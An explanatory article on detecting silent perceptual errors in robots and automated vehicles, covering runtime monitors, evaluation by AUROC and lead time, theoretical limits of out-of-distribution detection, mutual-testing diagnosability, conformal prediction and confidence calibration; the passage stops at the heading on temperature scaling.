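# Detecting silent perceptual errors in robots and other embodied agents

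## What a silent perceptual error is

Robots, drones and automated vehicles depend on a perception system, which uses software, now usually a trained neural network, to turn data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene. A silent perceptual error occurs when a perception component produces a wrong output and no part of the system flags it before the robot acts on it. The robot then carries on instead of stopping or calling for help. Much of the research on these errors comes from automated driving, and some comes from aviation and from robots that handle objects.

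In an invented example, a household robot is clearing a kitchen table with low sun coming through the window. Its vision software labels a drinking glass as a plastic cup, with a confidence of 0.97. Confidence is the score, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to its own output. The gripper closes with the light force that suits a cup weighing a few grams. When the arm lifts, the glass slips out and breaks.

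Every stage from the camera to the arm worked as designed, yet the glass broke. The camera delivered an image of the right size at the right time. Glare had washed out the rim of the glass, but bright pixels are valid data. The detector, the network that finds and names objects, produced a box, a label and a score in the usual format. The tracker links detections from one frame to the next and stores them in a map of the table. Because the sun had not moved, the tracker received the same label at the same spot twenty times in a row, and the label counted as settled. The planner retrieved the stored grip for a plastic cup and found a collision-free path, which the arm followed within its limits. Each stage checks that its input has the right form and that its own job succeeded, but none compares the label with the glass. The correct description of the scene, which engineers call the ground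 truth, is available for a labelled set of test images but not while the robot is working.

The same chain exists in cars. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, divide it into sensing, perception and control, with control planning the car's route from perception's output. Conventional safety monitors do not reliably catch perception errors, because they check the system's decisions and, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), often assume the perceived state of the world is correct. Faults that enter early therefore propagate down the pipeline, as *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes.

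*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the firm STATE16, gives a warehouse example. A mobile robot is told to drive to a pallet. Its map is out of date, so the aisle appears clear, and the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions allows the command because fetching a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. At 1.2 metres per second, with a 0.25-second delay before braking, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something hidden from view cuts the reliable clearance to 0.8 metres, the robot should not be driving at that speed, even though every check has passed.

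### What counts as silent, and what counts as an error

Or contrasts silent failures with visible ones, such as a program crashing, a sensor disconnecting or a controller returning an error. A loose camera cable or a blocked window on a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) is also a visible failure if the sensor reports it. The robot may be blind for a while, but it can use the report as a signal to stop. A robot that recognises a hazard but handles it badly has not made a perceptual error either. If the household robot had labelled the glass correctly and then gripped it too lightly, the fault would lie in the planner, and better vision would not have prevented the damage.

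The boundary between silent and visible errors is less clear in practice. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated robot episodes that had failed but that a loose success flag marked as successes. In the transfer task, the failures that the researchers induced changed the mass the arm was carrying, which altered the movement of the joints. A detector that read only the arm's joint data caught these failures almost perfectly. The researchers warn against taking this as good news, because the detector had caught ordinary execution failures with the wrong label. For joint data to miss a failure, the object would need to shift in the gripper without disturbing the arm. In the kitchen example, the extra weight of the glass would also show in the joint data as soon as the arm lifted. But the gripper would already have closed with the wrong force, so the error would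 have been silent when a warning was useful.

An object detector can be wrong in four ways. It can give an object the wrong class, as with the glass, miss an object, report a ghost object where there is nothing (a reflection in the window, for example), or put a real object in the wrong position. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists wrong size instead of wrong position, but the two overlap, since in both cases the box fits its object badly.

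How wrong a prediction must be to count as an error is a matter of convention. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Like most work in the field, it scores a predicted box by intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual threshold is 0.5, but the paper requires 0.7 for landing. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to the left scores 0.6, so it is correct under the usual threshold but an error under the paper's. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), which uses lidar scans of roads, counts an object as missed when no prediction of a matching class lies within three metres of its centre. An object that the detector places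 four metres from its true position is therefore labelled the same as one it overlooks.

Missed objects are the hardest of the four to notice, because the detector draws no bounding box and so gives no confidence score that could be low. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use the term "silent failure" for this case, in which a detector confidently returns an empty result when there are people in the picture. Some errors matter more than others. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian on the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour.

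### Where the errors come from

Many errors follow a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In one kind of shift, the scene contains the usual things but the image of it has changed. Ferreira and colleagues list fog, snow, night, sunset and sensor defects as examples. Water drops on the lens have the same effect, and dirt would too. In a second kind, familiar objects look different or appear in unusual situations, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter coats, or when a truck is lying on its side. In a third kind, the scene contains objects for which the model has no category. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes whose categories do not include dogs.

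The dog is a problem because engineers train these networks as if every input belonged to one of the known categories. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. Such a network has no output for "none of these". In 2023, Cheng and colleagues gave a handwritten-digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothes, and it gave about 4,000 of them a digit label with a score between 0.95 and 1. This was a toy task, and how far to trust the scores of larger networks depends on their calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy.

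Perceptual errors also occur on familiar input. An object half hidden behind another is hard to detect even if the training data contained many such cases, and the driving survey by Yatbaz and colleagues names transparent objects as a further source of error. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, use the term "generalisation errors" for mistakes on inputs of the same kind as the training data, and attribute them to networks that have fitted noise in that data or have seen too little variety. Networks also often handle unfamiliar input correctly, as Dario and colleagues stress. The household robot might correctly identify a mug of a new design but fail on a type of glass it has seen a thousand times. Detecting unfamiliar input is therefore a different task from detecting errors, even if a method for one can partly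 substitute for a method for the other.

### Models without a list of objects

In the kitchen example, the log contains the entry "plastic cup, 0.97". A person can find it afterwards, and a second program could in principle check it before the robot acts. A vision-language-action model leaves no such entry. It is a single network that maps camera images and an instruction, such as "clear the table", directly to movements of the arm and gripper. It need not produce a bounding box or a label that distinguishes a cup from a glass. The only outward sign of the mistake is the weak grip, which would be correct for many other objects.

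This removes what many checks examine. Without boxes, a monitor cannot test whether a box flickers from frame to frame or whether its distance agrees with a depth sensor. According to Or, such models can output waypoints, code or internal action codes, and the format may change between versions, so a safety filter that expects a known state and known limits has no fixed input to check.

One answer is to restore an explicit description of the scene. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) separates a language model that plans from a symbolic program that checks the plan against safety rules. According to the paper, this gives proven guarantees that end-to-end vision-language-action models currently cannot. But the guarantees can only be as good as the scene description. If the entry is "plastic cup", the checker would approve the light grip because its rules allow that grip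 for a plastic cup.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does not need an object list. It trains a visual detector on a robot's successful and failed runs, and adds a predictor that estimates where a proposed action will lead. The alarm is for task failure, so an engineer could not tell from it whether the robot had misread the scene or had read it correctly and moved badly.

### What a monitor is and where it can look

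A monitor is a component that runs alongside the perception component and raises an alarm when an output appears untrustworthy. Without the ground truth, it must rely on indirect signs. Schotschneider and colleagues group the methods by whether they look for these signs in the network's input, its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer), or its output.

A monitor could detect the error at any of these places. An input monitor might detect that the image is far brighter than the training images. One on the internal activations might detect a pattern unlike those that real plastic cups produced in training, and one on the output might detect that the label switches between "cup" and "glass" as the robot comes closer. But all three could just as easily miss the error. The glare may cover only a few pixels, the activations may be typical of cups (since the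 network did classify the glass as a cup), and the label may stay the same.

Dario and colleagues built three working checks for their runway detector and arranged them in series. Two run before the network because they need only its input. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted landing approach, and the other measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image and rejects values that were rare in training. The last check compares the values in the layer just before the network's output with those from correct detections in training.

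Schotschneider and colleagues judge that input monitors catch obvious anomalies but have difficulty with subtle ones. They find that monitors on internal activations reveal more about the cause of an error but often need a lot of computing power, and that output monitors are simple but less reliable because networks tend to be confident even when they are wrong. Computing power has become less of an obstacle. The monitor in *TRIM* reduces the activations of a lidar detector to five statistics per channel, such as the mean and the maximum. This takes under a millisecond per frame on a high-end graphics card, and the small network that reads the statistics needs 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Ferreira and colleagues also allow for monitors that use a source outside the network, a second sensor that serves as a reference.

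The literature that these surveys cover has a more serious weakness. Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate sixteen monitoring methods published between 2019 and 2024. Most are designed to flag unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and only one is designed to detect missed objects. In 2024, Ferreira and colleagues found evaluation methods so varied and results so contradictory that they declined to say which techniques work. In 2026, Dario and colleagues still describe the field as fragmented, with each community addressing one part of the problem.

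The designer decides what the system does after an alarm. In the driving survey by Yatbaz and colleagues, a highly automated car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, while a less automated one hands control back to the driver. Both responses carry risks. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. The household robot can more easily respond by looking again from another side, but doing so every two seconds would greatly slow down its table clearing.

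### How to measure a monitor

A monitor's detection rate is the share of perceptual errors that trigger its alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that do. Most monitors compute a score and raise the alarm above some threshold, so a designer can always raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

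The best monitor in *TRIM*, by Yatbaz and colleagues, reached an AUROC of 0.704 on 6,019 test frames from the driving data set NuScenes. This means that, given one frame with a missed object and one without, it ranks them correctly about 70% of the time. An alarm based only on the detector's own low confidence reached 0.436, which is worse than chance (0.5). The probable reason, according to *TRIM*, is that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

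A monitor must also raise the alarm soon enough, which none of these figures measures. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment when it is too late to avoid harm. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that processes ten frames a second and keeps moving until the monitor reacts. Suppose Or's warehouse robot runs at the same frame rate and its detector has missed an obstacle two metres ahead. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, so it has 1.05 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.875 seconds. A monitor that takes five frames to raise the alarm leaves a lead time of 0.375 seconds, and one that takes ten frames is too late.

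Some monitors try to warn of an error before it occurs. In *TRIM*, a version that predicted misses half a second ahead scored an AUROC of 0.697, about the same as for the current frame (0.692), and 0.668 at 2.5 seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues concede that part of this performance may simply reflect that errors persist, since a detector that is missing a cyclist now will often still be missing the cyclist a moment later.

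The greatest difficulty is that errors are rare. Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the robot processes 100,000 frames, of which 100 contain an error. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones on the 99,900 correct frames, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are right. At ten frames a second, 100,000 frames take less than three hours, with an alarm about every two seconds. Zimmermann and colleagues speak of alarm fatigue. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.09 per cent.

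Those invented rates were generous. The best *TRIM* monitor had a false-alarm rate of 64.2 per cent when set to catch 90 per cent of the frames with a missed object, and 75.9 per cent when set to catch 95 per cent. At the 90 per cent setting, about one in five of its alarms would still be right, a much higher share than for the invented monitor, because 15.25 per cent of all frames in the test data contained an error. Even alarms scattered at random would be right about 15 per cent of the time. With one error per thousand frames, the same rates would yield roughly one true alarm in 700. The share of alarms that are right therefore applies to other data only if errors are equally common there.

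Counting frames is also somewhat artificial, because a robot breaks a glass once, not once per frame. If the 100 wrong frames form ten one-second events, a detection rate of 90 per cent can mean that the monitor caught nine events in full and missed the tenth, or that it caught all ten, each a tenth of a second late. The robot breaks a glass only in the first case.

Grouping also changes the number of false alarms. If the 4,995 false alarms come in runs of ten, each set off by the same patch of glare, they amount to about 500 interruptions, or one every twenty seconds. If they are scattered singly, there are nearly 5,000 interruptions for only ten real events, and the share of alarms that are right falls to 0.2 per cent. Scattered alarms are easier to remove. A rule that waits for three alarms in a row would leave only about a dozen of them, provided that they occur independently, and would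 reduce lead time by two frames, or 0.2 seconds. The rule would do little about alarms caused by glare, which lasts as long as the sun stays in the same position.

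## Theory: what can be known about errors without the right answer

Suppose the glare in the kitchen example is so strong that the drinking glass and a plastic cup of the same shape would produce exactly the same image. A monitor that receives only the image then has the same input in both cases, so if it raises an alarm for the glass, it also raises a false alarm for the cup. Adding randomness does not help, because the alarm then has the same probability in both cases. On such pairs the detection rate always equals the false-alarm rate, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. More training data or a larger network cannot change this.

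### Scenes that produce the same image

Roboticists describe a sensor as a function h that turns the state of the world, x, into a reading, y = h(x). The preimage of a reading is the set of all states that would produce it. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) gives the example of a proximity sensor that returns "true" within five centimetres of a wall. The preimage of "true" contains every position close enough to any wall, and the robot cannot tell from the reading alone which of these positions it is in. A camera distinguishes far more states, but it does not record what lies behind an object, and a pixel at its maximum value stays there however much brighter the scene gets. If the preimage of an image contains one state in which the network's output is right and another in which it is wrong, the image alone is not enough to determine whether the output is right.

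A second sensor can rule out some of the candidate states, because the true state must lie in the preimages of both readings. Glass and thin plastic feel different when tapped, so if the robot taps the object before gripping it, only one of the two candidates remains. The second sensor has to group the states differently from the first. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) defines two sensors as equivalent if they sort the states into the same groups, and an equivalent sensor adds no information. A second camera of the same model, mounted right beside the first, is nearly equivalent, since the glare washes out both images.

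Moving the camera to the side works like adding a sensor, because the sun no longer reflects into the lens. Later frames help for the same reason, if something has moved in the meantime. The twenty identical labels in the kitchen example gave little more evidence than one would have, because the robot, the table and the sun had all stayed where they were. A moving car gets new viewpoints as it drives, but waiting for each extra frame reduces the lead time.

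Prior knowledge, by contrast, makes some members of the preimage more probable than others without removing any. If 19 in 20 such objects on kitchen tables are plastic cups, and the images are identical, the label "plastic cup" has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The robot can decide that this risk is too high for a light grip. But the figure is for kitchens in general. In a household that owns only glasses, the label is always wrong, and the robot cannot tell this from the image.

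Real sensors are noisy, so *h* should return a range of possible readings with a probability for each, as *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) explains. Two scenes then seldom produce the same image every time, but some images may come from either scene. For those images, a monitor can do no better than choose the more probable scene, and it will sometimes be wrong.

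### Can a monitor learn to recognise unfamiliar input?

Many monitors check for unfamiliar input instead of errors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when any algorithm can learn to detect such input. It is an extended version of their 2022 conference paper.

In the set-up used by Fang and colleagues, the algorithm receives n labelled examples, all from the familiar distribution. In use, an unknown share of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution. The algorithm must sort the familiar inputs into their classes and flag the rest. It picks one classifier from a fixed collection, such as all networks of a certain design. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss on the mixed inputs. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk available in the collection as n grows, at a rate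 that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

If every possible pair is allowed, the task is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The only exception is the trivial case where all the classifiers flag the same inputs. Suppose that 20 per cent of the familiar images and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones are the same washed-out picture, and that the others are easy to tell apart. If unfamiliar objects make up 1 per cent of the inputs, a classifier that lets the washed-out picture pass is wrong on 0.2 per cent of all inputs, and one that flags it is wrong on 19.8 per cent. If unfamiliar objects make up 90 per cent, the error rates are 18 per cent for letting it pass and 2 per cent for flagging it. The training examples contain no unfamiliar images, so they are the same in both situations. The algorithm therefore picks its classifier in the same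 way in both, and cannot come close to the best choice each time.

The algorithm is not given the share of unfamiliar inputs, so its classifier must be close to optimal on familiar inputs alone and on unfamiliar inputs alone. The proof shows that the task is therefore learnable only if the lowest risk on any mixture equals the weighted sum of the lowest risks on the two parts. In the example, the lowest risk on each part is zero, because never flagging is perfect on the familiar images and always flagging is perfect on the unfamiliar ones. But on an even mixture every classifier has a risk of at least 10 per cent, so the condition fails.

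The task can remain unlearnable even when the two kinds of input never overlap. This theorem concerns collections of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a condition that normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning works. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. With more inputs than that, none of the classifiers can make at least one of the possible divisions into familiar and unfamiliar, and real inputs could be divided that way.

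For fully connected networks, the theory allows learning without overlap exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. However, Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for detectors that rank inputs and are judged by AUROC. It rules out learning without overlap once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) × log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension. For a d of one billion, this threshold is less than a trillion, and two 24-bit colour pixels can take about 280 trillion combinations of values.

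The task can be learnable if the situations are restricted. With finitely many familiar distributions, as with a finite number of training sets, it is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, one classifier must be close to optimal both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them. Fang and colleagues consider the task learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

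*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one rate of improvement must hold for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may depend on the situation. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. This is of limited help to a robot's developer, because if the number of examples needed depends on what the robot will encounter, the developer cannot tell from the training data alone whether there are enough.

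### Why unlabelled images do not reveal the accuracy

A developer might settle for knowing how often the network is wrong in a new house, without knowing which images it gets wrong. The robot can collect thousands of images there, but they are unlabelled. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the error rate cannot be estimated from such images without assumptions about how they differ from the training data.

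An invented example shows why. The test set from the old house has 1,000 pictures of glasses and 1,000 of plastic cups. A bright highlight appears in 700 of the glass pictures and 100 of the cup pictures. The network answers "glass" when it finds a highlight and "cup" otherwise, so it makes 400 errors, or 20 per cent. In the new house the robot takes 2,000 pictures, 1,160 of which show a highlight.

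One explanation, which statisticians call covariate shift, is that the lighting and the mix of objects have changed, but the share of pictures showing a glass is the same as in the old house for each kind of picture. That share is 87.5 per cent for pictures with a highlight and 25 per cent for those without one. Another explanation, called label shift, is that the new household owns more glasses, but glasses and cups look just as they did. With 1,600 glasses and 400 cups, the old highlight rates for glasses and cups produce exactly 1,160 highlights.

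| What has stayed the same | Glasses in the 2,000 pictures | Glasses labelled "cup" | Cups labelled "glass" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each kind of picture means (covariate shift) | 1,225 | 210 | 145 | 17.75% |
| How each kind of object looks (label shift) | 1,600 | 480 | 40 | 26% |

The pictures are the same in both rows, and only the true labels differ. The network does better in the new house than in the old one in the upper row, and worse in the lower row. Garg and colleagues prove the general version for two bell-shaped distributions, showing that a method that gives the right error rate under covariate shift gives a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa.

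Their main proposition is that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new images and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one rule for labelling the new images. The developer can then use that rule to calculate the accuracy. If two rules are possible, they disagree on some images, and a classifier that matches one of the rules on those images has a different accuracy under each rule. The developer can't tell from the available information which accuracy is correct.

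The result also limits monitors. If a monitor flagged every error and nothing else, the developer could work out the accuracy by counting the alarms. So no monitor can be perfect under every kind of shift if it has only labelled data from the old house and unlabelled images from the new one.

The error rate can still be estimated in practice when the assumptions fit. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old images below it equals the known error rate on the old data. The share of new images below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. On image and language benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they stress that it, too, must fail for some shifts. It would fail badly on images like the glass in the glare, which the network labels wrongly with a confidence of 0.97.

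### Modules that check one another

Comparing a module's output with that of a second module adds evidence. If a camera-based detector reports a cup and a depth-based one reports a glass, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, because it would look the same whichever detector was wrong. With three modules, of which at most one is wrong, any disagreement identifies the faulty module, because the other two agree.

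The general theory comes from computer hardware. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966 report, published as a paper in 1967) describes a system of n units that test one another. A working unit always judges correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, but a faulty unit may return any verdict. The task is to identify all faulty units from the complete set of verdicts, assuming there are at most t of them.

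When up to t units may be faulty, identifying the faulty ones from the units' checks of one another requires at least 2t + 1 units. For example, six modules, three using cameras and three using lidar, are not enough if up to three may be faulty. If every module passes those of its own kind and fails those of the other kind, the results are the same whichever group is faulty. A seventh module would give one group a majority.

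Each unit must also have at least t others testing it. Otherwise all its testers could be faulty, and their results would be worthless. Preparata and colleagues give the example of a ring of five units, each testing the next. Five units meet the minimum number for locating two faults, but each has only one tester. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 reports it, and units 2, 3 and 4 find no faults. If units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 2 may still happen to pass unit 3, and all the results can be the same as before. When each unit tests the next two in the ring, the system can locate any two faults.

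*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. For the general case, it added a third condition, restated in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020): for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units must together test more than p units outside the group. This rules out systems that have many tests but concentrate them on a few units.

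Antonante and colleagues apply the theory to the modules with which a car works out its own position. A test can be a simple plausibility check. For example, the map module rejects the satellite receiver's reading if it places the car at a point that the map shows as water. The example system has eleven modules, which would be enough for five faults if only the number of modules mattered. But one module has only two testers, which lowers the limit to two, and one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group, which lowers it to one. The calculation requires only a diagram of the tests, so a designer can do it before building anything and see where another test would help most.

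Tests between successive moments raise the limit on how many faults the monitor can locate. In a part of the same system that updates 100 times a second, the monitor can locate one fault using a single moment, and up to three using three successive moments linked by tests. However, the theory counts a module at each moment as a separate unit, so a single module that gives a wrong reading at all three moments counts as three faults. This limits the practical gain, because the silent errors that matter most tend to last.

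The assumption least suited to perception is that a working module's verdict is always correct. A processor that repeats another's calculation should get the same result, but a camera and a lidar can disagree about an object because one has a better view of it. *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, a later paper by Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), therefore describes weaker kinds of test, including some that can miss faults or raise false alarms. The paper notes that two classifiers trained on similar data may report the same wrong label, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

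If glare misleads two of three modules in the same way, they agree with each other and outvote the correct one, which can be worse than missing a fault. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers at most one fault among three modules, but the verdicts alone are not enough to tell when that limit has been exceeded. Experiments are needed to measure how often separate systems fail together.

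For tests that are only right most of the time, the 2022 paper gives a statistical guarantee. The designer runs the diagnosis on m labelled examples and counts the wrong decisions about which faults are present. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected number of wrong decisions per future case exceeds the sample average by at most N × √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)), where N is the number of possible faults. The driving system that Antonante and colleagues monitored in simulation had 16 possible faults. With 10,000 labelled examples and a δ of 5 per cent, the margin for that system is about 0.22 wrong decisions per case. The guarantee assumes that future faults come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

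### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed, replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any network, however badly calibrated, but is not meant to identify individual errors. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the engineer sets aside some labelled images that were not used in training.

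Suppose there are 99 such calibration images and the engineer accepts an error level of 10 per cent. Each image gets a score, for example 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label, so a higher score means the network did worse on that image. A cup that the network recognised with a confidence of 0.97 scores 0.03, and a glass for which the label "glass" received only 0.02 scores 0.98.

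The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For n calibration images and an error level α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.72, the prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores 0.72 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.28. If the network gives 0.55 to "cup" and 0.40 to "glass", the set contains both, and the robot can choose a grip that is safe for either.

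The set for a new image is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the 100 images (the 99 old ones and the new one) are equally probable in any order. Leaving ties aside, the new image's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. The proof makes no assumption about the network or the kind of images.

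Engineers can set a monitor's alarm threshold on a robot in the same way. If the 99 scores are the monitor's readings on correct outputs, raising the alarm only for readings above the 90th smallest keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10 per cent. This does not guarantee any particular detection rate, because that would require readings from recorded errors, which are much harder to collect.

### What the 90 per cent is an average of

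The guarantee holds only on average across images. Suppose that 90 per cent of the images in a kitchen are free of glare and their sets contain the right label 98 per cent of the time, while the sets for the 10 per cent with glare contain it only 18 per cent of the time. The average is still 90 per cent, so the guarantee holds, even though the sets usually omit the right label when low sun causes glare. The glass from the kitchen example is among the 10 per cent of cases in which the guarantee allows the set to omit the right label. Because "cup" has a confidence of 0.97, the set contains only that label and gives the robot no reason to hesitate.

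The 90 per cent figure is also an average over all the sets of calibration images that the engineer might have drawn. The coverage with any one set of 99 images can be higher or lower. Across sets, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points if no scores are tied.

A guarantee for each individual image would be better, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. Calibration data almost never contain the same image twice, so engineers cannot estimate how often the network errs on an exact image without assuming that similar images have similar error rates. They can still calibrate separately for groups of images, such as those with and without glare, but the robot must then recognise which group an image belongs to, and each group needs its own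 labelled images.

### When conditions change

Data from a working robot can easily violate exchangeability, because each frame resembles the ones just before it and the light changes between noon and evening. In the example above, suppose that the share of images with glare rises from 10 to 50 per cent in winter. Coverage then falls to 58 per cent, even with the same network and threshold. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) analyses this kind of change, in which the new conditions mix the same groups of data in different proportions. Coverage drops below the promised level when the harder groups become more common and rises above it when the easier ones do. The paper offers a method for cases where the new proportions are unknown. The method assumes that the groups themselves stay the same, so it does not apply to a kind of glare that none of them contains.

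Other methods give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. The correct weight is how common an image is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the old ones. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) reports that this ratio is rarely known in practice, and that estimating it introduces errors that invalidate the exact guarantee. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists further approaches, including one for label shift, which assumes that each kind of object looks the same as before. Choosing between weighting by image and correcting for label shift means choosing a row in the table of glasses and cups, and unlabelled images alone are not enough to tell which row is right. Approaches based on robust optimisation protect against every shift up to a chosen size, so they require an assumption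 about how large the shift will be rather than what kind it will be.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) presents a method that needs no prior information about the type of shift. It uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to estimate how much coverage has been lost, and then reduces the loss. The method uses optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match another. Because one set of images can have two possible labellings, the estimate cannot be exact for every shift. The robot must also have already collected images in the new conditions.

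Some methods for sequential data still assume that all observations come independently from one distribution, and aim for a guarantee that covers the whole sequence at once. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* describes how Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) achieve this with a more cautious threshold at each step, which makes the prediction sets larger.

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption about the distribution and adjusts the threshold after each prediction. A miss makes the next sets larger and a success makes them slightly smaller, so the long-run share of misses settles near the chosen level. However, the misses can be concentrated in one period. A robot that works for ten hours and may be wrong 10 per cent of the time could be wrong for one whole hour and still meet the target. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* therefore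 distinguishes a guarantee for a procedure's whole lifetime from one for its recent reliability.

The adjustment also requires the right answer soon after each prediction. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in one second can check the prediction one second later. The household robot learns that the cup was a glass only when the glass breaks, and if the light grip holds, the robot may never find out.

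## Benchmark experiments on confidence and calibration

A household robot may never find out whether a label was right, but researchers with a labelled test set can compare every confidence score with the ground truth. If a vision model's confidence dropped whenever the model was wrong, the robot would need no separate monitor, because the model already produces a score with each output. Most benchmark studies measure calibration, which is how closely the scores match the model's actual accuracy. For example, nine in ten outputs scored 0.9 should be right. Using confidence to detect errors also requires wrong outputs to score lower than right ones, which good calibration does not guarantee.

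### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the outputs into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of them. For each bin they take the gap between the mean confidence and the accuracy, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

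Suppose a network labels 1,000 pictures. On 800 of them its mean confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90, and on the other 200 its mean confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.50. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. This network is overconfident, but an underconfident network with the same gaps would also have an ECE of 0.06.

The 800 high-scoring pictures include 80 errors. If an engineer set all 800 scores to 0.90, confidence would match accuracy in that group, but the 80 wrong labels would have the same score as the 720 right ones, so no alarm threshold could separate them.

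Real models can behave in much the same way. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) showed photographs of food to Qwen2-VL, an open model that answers questions about images, and asked it to pick the dish from four options and state its confidence as a number. The version with two billion parameters stated about 0.9 almost every time and was right about 90 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence therefore had an ECE of only 0.011, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.56, barely above chance. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a far better AUROC, 0.95. Choosing between the two scores by ECE would have favoured the stated confidence, which is nearly useless for detecting errors.

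### Temperature scaling

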